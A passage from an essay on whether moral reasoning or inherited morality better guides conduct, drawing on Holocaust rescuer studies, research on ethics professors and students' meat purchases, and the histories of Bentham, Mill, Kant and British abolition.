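The Oliners doubted the common view that the Nazi period shows schools should teach children to think for themselves. According to Westhues, they quoted a warning that independence of mind may "promise the philosopher but deliver the tyrant". A person who learns to ignore authority may also learn to ignore other people's claims on her. In *Embracing the Other*, the Oliners mention Horst Mahler, a founder of the West German terrorist group the Red Army Faction. He began by wanting to save the world, came to care only about his fellow revolutionaries, and ended up indifferent even to them.

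The Oliners thought reasoning played a secondary part in making people altruistic, and that close relationships with many different kinds of people mattered more. They did not think close relationships within a single group were enough, because they had met non-rescuers who were devoted to their families and churches but had turned away Jews who begged for help.

However, rescuers had to defy the rules around them. In Poland, the Nazis could kill a rescuer's whole family, and elsewhere the penalty might be a concentration camp. Someone who hid a Jew because her church taught her to love her neighbour was following one norm, but she was breaking the law and perhaps going against most of her street. Obedience alone was not enough, because she had to judge which authority deserved to be obeyed.

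Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley (2005) provide some evidence for this objection in *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust*. In 1991 they interviewed 80 rescuers who had moved to North America and 73 bystanders, most of whom had lived on the same streets as the rescuers in Europe. They chose rescuers whom nobody had honoured or interviewed before, and they did not mention the war until participants had finished the personality tests. On a 14-item test of autonomy, rescuers averaged 10.3 and bystanders 7.4. Rescuers also scored much higher on the most advanced kind of moral reasoning tested (10.8 against 4.1), which distinguished them better than any of the other six traits. A third group, who had left Europe before the war, resembled the bystanders more than the rescuers, which suggests that the rescuers were the unusual group.

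These tests took place more than forty years after the events, and hiding people from the Gestapo for two years could have made the rescuers more independent. The autonomy test also measured whether people go along with a group, not whether they had worked out their own morality. Rescuers may have been better at resisting pressure than their neighbours and still have inherited the values they refused to give up. The Oliners were probably right that independence is not enough, but they seem to have underrated how much of it a rescuer needed.

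Memory is a more serious problem for what the Oliners said about parents. Einolf (2010), in *Does extensivity form part of the altruistic personality*, points out that rescuers may have come to see themselves as responsible for all humanity only after the rescues, to explain what they had done. The Oliners did check motives with the people who had been in hiding. Of the survivors, 83% thought their rescuers had acted out of fairness or care, and 87% of rescuers gave such reasons themselves. But the survivors had not seen how the rescuers' parents disciplined them, so nobody could check those memories, and people who are proud of what they did may remember their parents more kindly.

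Einolf tested part of the Oliners' theory on a national sample of Americans, who rated how obliged they would feel to help in various situations. Those who felt strong obligations to strangers as well as to family were more likely to volunteer and give to charity. The study avoids relying on wartime memories, but volunteering might itself widen a person's sense of obligation, and volunteers rarely risk their lives.

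### Professors of ethics

Few people reason about morality as much as professors of ethics, so we might expect them to behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years testing this. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), they surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, from universities in five American states. About 58% of the people they contacted replied. Respondents rated how good or bad various acts were, then reported what they did themselves. The questions covered voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, among other things.

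The ethicists held stricter views on some of these issues but did not behave significantly better on any of them. For example, 60% of them said regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

Professors may misreport their own conduct, so Schwitzgebel and Rust checked some of their answers against records. They had many respondents' voting histories and had sent professors three emails that appeared to come from students. BioEdge (2025) reports that ethicists answered 62% of these emails and non-philosophers 58%, which was not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered about 64%.

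Other measures gave similar results. Most philosophers at a conference rated the ethicists in their departments no better behaved than colleagues who worked on metaphysics and epistemology. Ethicists voted about as often as other professors, while political scientists voted more often. Ethicists were no more courteous in conference sessions, though environmental ethicists left less litter. Ethics books go missing from university libraries more often than other philosophy books, but nobody knows who took them.

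*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), an earlier version of the survey paper, sets out several ways in which philosophical reflection might affect conduct. They lead to different predictions:

| What reflection does | Ethicists' conduct compared with other professors' | How well their conduct fits their own views |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals moral truths, and people act on them | Better | Better than for others |
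| It changes neither beliefs nor conduct | The same | The same as for others |
| It supplies excuses | The same or worse | Better than for others, because their views shift to suit their conduct |
| It reveals moral truths, but people don't act on them | The same | Possibly worse than for others |

The prediction in the top row fits the results poorly. The bottom row fits the results for meat, since ethicists were more likely than other professors to condemn eating it but about as likely to eat it. No row fits all the results, because ethicists' conduct matched their views more closely than other professors' did on voting, but less closely on charity.

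All this assumes that ethicists did not start out worse than their colleagues. If people who are troubled by their own behaviour are drawn to ethics, years of reflection might have brought them up to average. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge relying on this assumption and on another, that ethicists reflect more than other professors on the practical questions in their own lives.

The study is also a limited test of reasoning against inheritance, because chemists and ethicists both reason for a living and both probably learned as children that they should call their mothers and answer people who write to them. An ethicist who thinks about these duties will mostly find that she already accepts them, so there is little for her reasoning to change.

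Eating meat is different because common-sense morality permits it but many philosophers argue against it. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again, ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues, and on some their views were more lenient. The exception was vegetarianism, on which ethicists held stricter views and reported better behaviour. One exception among so many comparisons could be chance, and the behaviour was self-reported. But we would expect this result if reasoning changes people's behaviour mainly when it leads them to a conclusion they were not brought up with.

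Schwitzgebel suggests another explanation in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2019), which is that most people try to be about as good as those around them, not good by some absolute standard. An ethicist might then reason that everyone should give away a tenth of their income, but give much less herself because she sees that her colleagues do.

### Students who discussed eating meat

Professors chose their profession, so differences between them may have existed before they studied any ethics. A controlled experiment avoids this problem. In 2020 Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published one that tested whether an ordinary ethics class changes what students do outside it. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a related video, and then discussed the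 subject in small groups for 50 minutes.

Afterwards, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had discussed charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among those who had discussed meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat fell from 52% to 45%. Among the others, it stayed at 52%.

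The same three researchers then ran a follow-up with 730 students, who all read an argument by the philosopher James Rachels. He starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause suffering without a good enough reason, which is almost the same principle Ruth learned when her parents stopped her pulling the cat's tail. Half the students also saw a film with footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, whether or not they had seen the film. Meat's share of the larger purchases fell from 51% to 42%, but stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken the class. The fall may have been greater among those who saw the film, but it is hard to be sure with receipts for only 113 of the students in the class.

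The receipts are better evidence than people's reports of their own behavior, but they cover a minority of the students and only their campus purchases. A student who bought pasta at lunch may have eaten a burger at home. In the first study, the researchers also handed out restaurant vouchers to measure food choices, but few students used them and no effect was detectable.

The researchers don't know which part of the class changed what students bought. Some students may have acted on Rachels's argument. Others may have deferred to their teacher, or noticed that their classmates were ordering the vegetarian dish. If so, the class worked partly by giving students a new group to take their habits from.

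A change of this kind can last. The economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante had some American undergraduates hear a 50-minute talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The students bought meat less often afterwards, by about five percentage points, and the effect showed no sign of fading over three years. But the talk gave them mainly facts rather than moral arguments, and those who cut down for their own health were not acting on a moral belief.

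### From belief to conduct

An argument can change what people do, as it did with the students, but people often accept a demanding conclusion without acting on it, as the professors did. *Embracing the Other* suggests that having a definite aim may make the difference. Many people who did nothing for Jews knew about the persecution, and some of them wept over it or despised the persecutors, but they had no such aim. Rescuers saw that a particular person needed a hiding place, false papers or the words of a Catholic prayer, often because someone had asked them directly.

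This would also explain why ethicists' conduct matched their views most closely on voting and least closely on charity. A voter knows what to do and when, whereas someone who thinks she should give more has to decide how much, to whom and when, and can put it off each time. Students who had just discussed meat only had to choose a different meal from a menu. Two issues in one survey are weak evidence, but if the explanation is right, Ruth would do better to plan what to cook next Sunday than to look for a stronger argument.

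None of these researchers compared people who had reasoned their way to a moral belief with people who had inherited the same one. The Oliners started with what people had done and worked back to their childhoods, Schwitzgebel and Rust compared professions, and the experiments on meat compared students who had heard an argument with students who had not. Nobody seems to have studied whether people who were convinced of a moral belief by an argument live up to it better or worse than people who grew up with it.

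Vegetarians would be good subjects for a study comparing the food receipts of people from Jain families with those of people persuaded by Rachels. The Jains would need to have moved away from home, since it is easy to avoid meat when all one's relatives do. Oliner and colleagues give some reason to expect the Jains to lapse sooner, because rescuers who followed a group's norms depended on its example and support, while those who acted on principle could carry on alone. But ten Boom learned her principle from her family and kept to it when most of her country did not, and some of the Jains may have inherited theirs in the same way.

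## What each approach has produced in history

Karnofsky supports his trust in a few principles by pointing out that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wanted equal rights for women, an end to slavery and no punishment for homosexual acts well before most people accepted any of these. If people who reason from principle regularly reach better moral views sooner than their neighbours, that is a strong argument for reasoning as they do.

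### Bentham and Mill as reformers

Bentham wrote his essay on sex between men in about 1785, when the penalty in England was hanging. In the essay, Bentham (1978), in *Offences Against One's Self*, says he has been "tormenting myself for years" to find a sufficient ground for such severity. On the principle of utility, which judges acts by the pleasure and pain they produce, he could find none. He considered the possible harms in turn:

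1. The act causes no pain, because both partners are willing. If one is unwilling, it is a different offence, a kind of rape.
2. It alarms nobody else, because nobody has to take part.
3. Its example can only lead other people to do the same, which is also harmless.

Montesquieu had claimed that sex between men weakened them. Bentham replied that it was common among the Greeks and Romans, who were famous soldiers. Voltaire had claimed that it would end the human race if it became general. Bentham answered that population depends mainly on the food supply, and that if people deserved burning for failing to have children, "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire".

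Hayek would have warned Bentham that a custom may have a reason nobody can find, as adding ash to maize did. But Bentham also looked at societies without the prohibition and found none of the predicted damage. His evidence is flawed because many of the Greek relationships he cites were between men and adolescent boys, whose willingness would not make the relationships acceptable today.

Bentham still called these acts "abominations" and the taste for them depraved. He seems to have kept the disgust he grew up with while rejecting the punishment, which is good evidence that a principle can correct an inherited judgement in someone who still feels its force. But he was afraid to publish the essay, and it first appeared in 1978, long after England had stopped hanging people for these acts.

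In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham argued that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby, so the law cannot protect babies and ignore animals on the ground that animals lack reason. He based animals' claim to protection on their capacity to suffer. He had no objection to killing them for food, because he thought they did not dread death and that a butcher usually killed them faster than nature would. In this case, a traditional morality had already produced much the same view. In 1776 the clergyman Humphry Primatt had argued from the Christian duty of mercy that pain is as much an evil to an animal as to a man.

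John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that wives' legal subordination was a relic of the rule of the strongest. He argued that nobody could know what women were naturally fit for while they grew up under it, and that there was no need to forbid women from doing jobs they could not do. Women had made the case before him, including Mary Wollstonecraft in 1792 and his wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, in 1851. Mill still assumed that a woman who married would normally choose housekeeping as her occupation.

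Parliament took a long time to agree with either man:

| Proposal | Date | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham: stop punishing sex between men | About 1785 | 1967, in England and Wales, for men over 21 in private |
| Bentham: protect animals from cruelty | 1789 | 1822, for cattle, horses and sheep |
| Mill: let women vote on the same terms as men | 1867, when the Commons rejected it by 196 to 73 | 1928 |

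### Kant's and Mill's mistakes

Kant also reasoned from principle in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, published in 1797, twelve years after Bentham wrote his essay. He recommended castration for what he called pederasty. He wrote that a child born outside marriage had entered the state like contraband goods, so the state could overlook the child's killing. He also argued that the head of a household could fetch back runaway servants, and that servants and all women should be denied the vote.

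None of this follows from Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. To condemn sex between men, he added the premise that it defeats nature's purpose for sex, yet he allowed a man and a woman to marry with no intention of having children. Some later Kantians have used his own account of marriage to defend same-sex marriage. His mistake here was mostly to treat a prejudice he had absorbed as a premise. His worry that employers could dictate their servants' votes was reasonable, but a secret ballot addresses it better than denying servants the vote.

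Kant's moral principle protects all rational beings, but he believed for decades that some of them were less rational than others. In an essay of 1788, he put Africans and Native Americans at the bottom of a scale of races, using information from travellers and defenders of slavery. By 1795 he was condemning European conquest and the slavery of the Caribbean sugar islands, though scholars disagree about whether he had given up the ranking.

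Mill's utilitarianism is more to blame for his views on empire. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years without visiting India, and in *On Liberty* he called despotism legitimate for "barbarians" if it improved them. Utilitarianism allows people to rule others without their consent whenever that does the most good. Mill's case for British rule therefore depended on how much good it was doing, which an official of the Company was badly placed to judge. Bentham, reasoning from the same principle, had told the French in 1793 to free their colonies. Burke, who distrusted such principles, had spent years attacking the Company's abuses, though he did not want Britain to leave India.

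### Revolutions

Burke's warning in 1790 against rebuilding a society from abstract principles looked prophetic after the Terror of 1793–94, when French revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death. But the Terror also violated the revolutionaries' principles. Their Declaration of the Rights of Man presumed accused people innocent, yet by June 1794 the courts were denying them defence lawyers. War and fear of treason help to explain why the revolutionaries abandoned their principles. They also applied those principles selectively. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) recounts that they refused women political equality, banned women's clubs and executed Olympe de Gouges, who had written a declaration of the rights of woman.

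Later critics, including Hayek, made Burke's charge against communism, where it is stronger. Acting on a theory about class and property, Soviet planners forced peasants onto collective farms, and more than five million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Officials treated reports of hunger as sabotage. Kant and Mill both wanted people to be free to criticise any doctrine, a safeguard the planners had removed. A philosopher's false conclusion usually harms nobody until someone with power acts on it and silences objections.

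### How Britain came to abolish slavery

Europeans shipped about twelve million Africans across the Atlantic as slaves. Ryrie (2015), in *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, writes that most people before the modern period regarded slavery, much like poverty, as regrettable but inescapable. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in its Caribbean colonies. Inherited religion, moral argument and the resistance of enslaved people all contributed to abolition.

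Christian tradition supported both sides of the debate over slavery. The Bible regulates slavery without condemning it, and many missionaries defended slavery so that slaveholders would let them preach. Jacobus Capitein, who had been enslaved as a child in Africa and became a Protestant minister, published a bestselling defence of it in 1742. Quakers in Pennsylvania had denounced slavery in 1688, but other Quakers went on owning slaves. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that Quakers shared values such as peace but had no fixed theology, so dissenters had more room to persuade the rest. Slavery depended on violence, and Quakers began giving it up to be better Quakers. This is the kind of reform from within that Burke and MacIntyre describe.

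Evangelicals opposed the slave trade partly because they believed God punished nations for their sins, a reason few people would accept now. After Britain lost its American colonies in 1783, many asked which sin God was punishing, and the slave trade was an obvious candidate. That same year, a court heard an insurance claim over the *Zong*, a ship whose crew had thrown more than 130 captives overboard.

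Argument had already discredited some of the excuses for slavery. Brown says that by the mid-eighteenth century critics were ridiculing the old legal theory that slaves were prisoners of war whose captors had spared their lives. But he found that for decades many people thought slavery was wrong and did nothing about it. He compares them with people today who know that farming is cruel and eat meat because "that's just what we do". In his view, the American Revolution made slavery a political issue because each side began blaming the other for it.

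The British anti-slavery campaign that began in 1787 had mass support. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* reports that Manchester's petition had 10,639 signatures, more than a fifth of the town's population. Many families stopped buying sugar. Ottobah Cugoano, a former slave, published what Recovered Histories' *Anti-Slavery Movement* calls the first major African contribution to the campaign. Industrialisation may also have helped. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) argues that it gave power to groups with different values and little financial stake in slavery.

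Enslaved people in Jamaica put pressure on Parliament. At the end of 1831, more than 50,000 of them rebelled under Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon. He had planned a peaceful strike, and King's Collections' *Uprising in Jamaica* records that only three white people died. The authorities hanged Sharpe and hundreds of others.

*Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, a draft paper by Leon-Ablan (2024), finds that MPs were more likely to support abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. It estimates that this explains 37 to 43 votes among the 192 constituencies in the sample. After a large revolt, the price of slaves in Jamaica fell, which made giving them up for compensation more attractive. Slaveholders eventually received £20 million, and the people they had enslaved received nothing. If Leon-Ablan is right,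 some of the votes that ended slavery were due more to slaveholders' financial interests than to moral beliefs.

Sharpe drew on all three sources. He told a missionary he had learned from the Bible that white people had no more right to enslave black people than black people had to enslave white people. This is very close to Sidgwick's axiom about how A and B may treat each other. Sharpe found the principle in an inherited scripture, worked out what it implied and led a strike because of it.

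### How protest corrects moral bias

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that argument alone could never have been enough, because the powerful are biased in favour of rules that benefit them. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she gives the example of the French philosopher Condorcet, who held that slavery and the subjection of women both violated people's rights. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but proposed freeing slaves over several decades so that their owners would not be ruined. He apparently did not notice that he was applying a sound principle unequally.

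Anderson compares moral inquiry with medical research, where doctors use blind trials because they know that hope distorts their judgement. In morality, the corresponding technique is what she calls contention, in which people subject to a rule complain, disobey, run away or strike until the powerful can no longer carry on as usual. Contention also supplies evidence. Slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not move south in numbers to become slaves, which was evidence against American slaveholders' claim that their slaves were happier than Northern wage workers.

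Anderson thinks people keep learning after they try out a new rule. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms on which they would work, and won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for. Brown's findings support this. Hardly any abolitionists asked enslaved people what they wanted, and nearly all expected freed people to carry on working much as before.

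Anderson's account explains the timing of abolition less well than it explains why Kant, Mill and Condorcet went wrong about people who were in no position to answer them. Slaves had resisted for thousands of years, but according to 80,000 Hours's summary of an interview with Brown, no lasting moral campaign against slavery arose before the British one. Resistance needed an audience that could be moved by it, and tradition and argument had helped to prepare one. Animals and very young children, moreover, cannot organise resistance, so somebody else has to reason or feel on their behalf.

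### Dropping invalid prohibitions

Condemning slavery meant recognising a wrong that people had overlooked, whereas Bentham argued in his essay on sex between men that people were condemning something harmless. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell count both as kinds of moral progress. As a young man, Buchanan had rejected the racism he grew up with. *What Is Moral Progress?* (Buchanan and Powell, 2018) starts from clear examples and sorts them into types instead of defining progress by a single principle. Its examples of invalid prohibitions that people rightly dropped include those on masturbation, interracial marriage and lending at interest. Buchanan and Powell add that an improvement counts as moral progress only if people's moral capacities improved or helped to bring it about. By that standard, a fall in slave prices was not moral progress even if it helped to free people.

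A society can pass on too many moral rules as well as too few. Some Fijian women missed a meal because they avoided octopus for no good reason, while England executed men under its law against sodomy.

Buchanan and Powell doubt that good arguments are enough to produce progress. As Cofnas summarises their theory, humans evolved to treat strangers as either threats or opportunities. Where people face disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, they tend to develop moralities that exclude outsiders, and where life is safe and prosperous they become more inclusive. If so, whether an argument for equality persuades people may depend on the conditions they live in.

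Cofnas objects that this can't explain why men's treatment of women improved. Men oppressed women because women had less power and men could ignore what they wanted, not because men saw them as a dangerous foreign group. That seems right, and it suggests that prosperity helps some excluded groups more than others.

### The reformers we remember

Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who settled in Pennsylvania in the 1730s, opposed slavery, capital punishment, meat, alcohol, tobacco and tea. He once entered a Quaker meeting in a soldier's uniform and stabbed a Bible in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice. He now seems far-sighted about slavery and eccentric about tea, but his neighbours could not have known which of his opinions would prevail.

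Historians remember reformers who turned out to be right much better than those who turned out to be wrong. Suppose people reasoning from principle made 200 unpopular proposals in the 1780s, and 40 of those proposals now look right. If historians remember all 40 successes and only 10 of the failures, the reasoners seem to have been right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

Nobody has made such a count, but reasoning from first principles certainly produced failures. Godwin concluded that promises were an evil. Bentham proposed a private company that would keep half a million poor people in workhouses under constant inspection. In the early twentieth century, many educated reformers reasoned that there would be less suffering if fewer disabled people were born, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under the laws that followed. Karnofsky himself has reservations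 about the historical argument.

The same selection makes tradition look better than it is. People who credit Quaker tradition with abolition seldom mention the churches whose traditions led them to defend slavery. Reasoning from principle can still be useful even if four in five of its surprising conclusions are wrong, because the fifth may be one that nobody would have reached otherwise, but only if other people can test the conclusions before anyone imposes them.

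### Judging the past by our own standards

We call Bentham ahead of his time because we share his views. A Victorian imperialist could have praised Mill's views on India for the same reason. If every generation judges the past by the morality it inherited, each will see history as progress toward its own views.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid this circle by judging how a change in belief came about instead of where it ended. If people changed their minds because they corrected a bias or discovered how a rule worked in practice, we have some reason to think the new belief is better, whatever we believed beforehand. For example, the slaves who escaped north refuted a factual claim that slaveholders relied on, and we can see that without assuming slavery is wrong.

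But we can't judge some cases without moral assumptions. White Southerners also organised in great numbers, against equal rights for black citizens, and they too called the new rules unacceptable. Anderson would answer that they were defending a privilege, whereas enslaved people were resisting domination. But telling a privilege from a right already requires some view of what people owe each other. Her method reduces how much we must assume, though probably no method could remove the need for moral assumptions entirely.

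### Whether liberal values spread because they are true

Huemer argued in 2016 that the direction of history is evidence for liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Over several centuries, societies around the world have moved towards these values on slavery, torture, war, democracy and women's suffrage. Genes change too slowly to explain this shift, and Huemer thinks a purely cultural explanation would need too many coincidences. He concludes that people have gradually recognised that liberalism is true.

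Cofnas offers an explanation that does not need moral truth:

1. Most people dislike being bullied. Nomadic hunter-gatherers let no man give orders to another, so liberal values within a group are partly a return to an old pattern.
2. Farming produced large, hierarchical societies that destroyed or absorbed the hunter-gatherers, but their subjects pushed back whenever they could.
3. Success spread. American colonists declared all men equal while keeping slaves, and an enslaved woman named Elizabeth Freeman then sued for her freedom in Massachusetts on the strength of similar words, and won.
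4. As governments suppressed violence, people became more sensitive to it and felt more empathy for each other.

On this account, self-interest and empathy drive the trend, and empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors care for relatives and cooperate. Cofnas also points out that a fall in violence need not reflect better values. The American murder rate fell by about half after the early 1990s, although Americans had disapproved of murder all along.

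Brown's history raises another difficulty for Huemer, whose example of the witnesses to a robbery depends on their not having talked to each other. Britain pressed other governments to end their slave trades, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the conclusion alone. Brown goes too far, however, in thinking that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force, since the slaves of Haiti freed themselves and fought off a British invasion.

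Realists, who hold that there are objective moral truths, can reply that empathy is one way people perceive them. Someone who feels for a slave notices how bad slavery is for him. Cofnas answers that evolution explains the feeling whether or not the feeling reveals anything. But evolution also explains eyesight, and a feeling's usefulness to our ancestors does not show that it misleads us. A slave who objects to a whipping is self-interested, but he also knows more about it than his owner does. If right and wrong depend partly on which rules everyone could accept, as Anderson believes, the slave's objection is evidence about morality. Cofnas's argument is more damaging to realists who think moral truth does not depend at all on what anybody wants or would accept. He concludes only that the trend, by itself, supports neither side.

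If self-interest fully explained the trend, the trend should stop where the majority has nothing to gain. Foreign aid fits that prediction. It takes less than 1% of the American federal budget, and in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought even that was too much. But concern for animals has grown in many countries, even though animals cannot vote, strike or sue. Cofnas can attribute this to empathy, but most people feel little for a chicken until someone like Bentham asks them why its suffering should count for less than a dog's.
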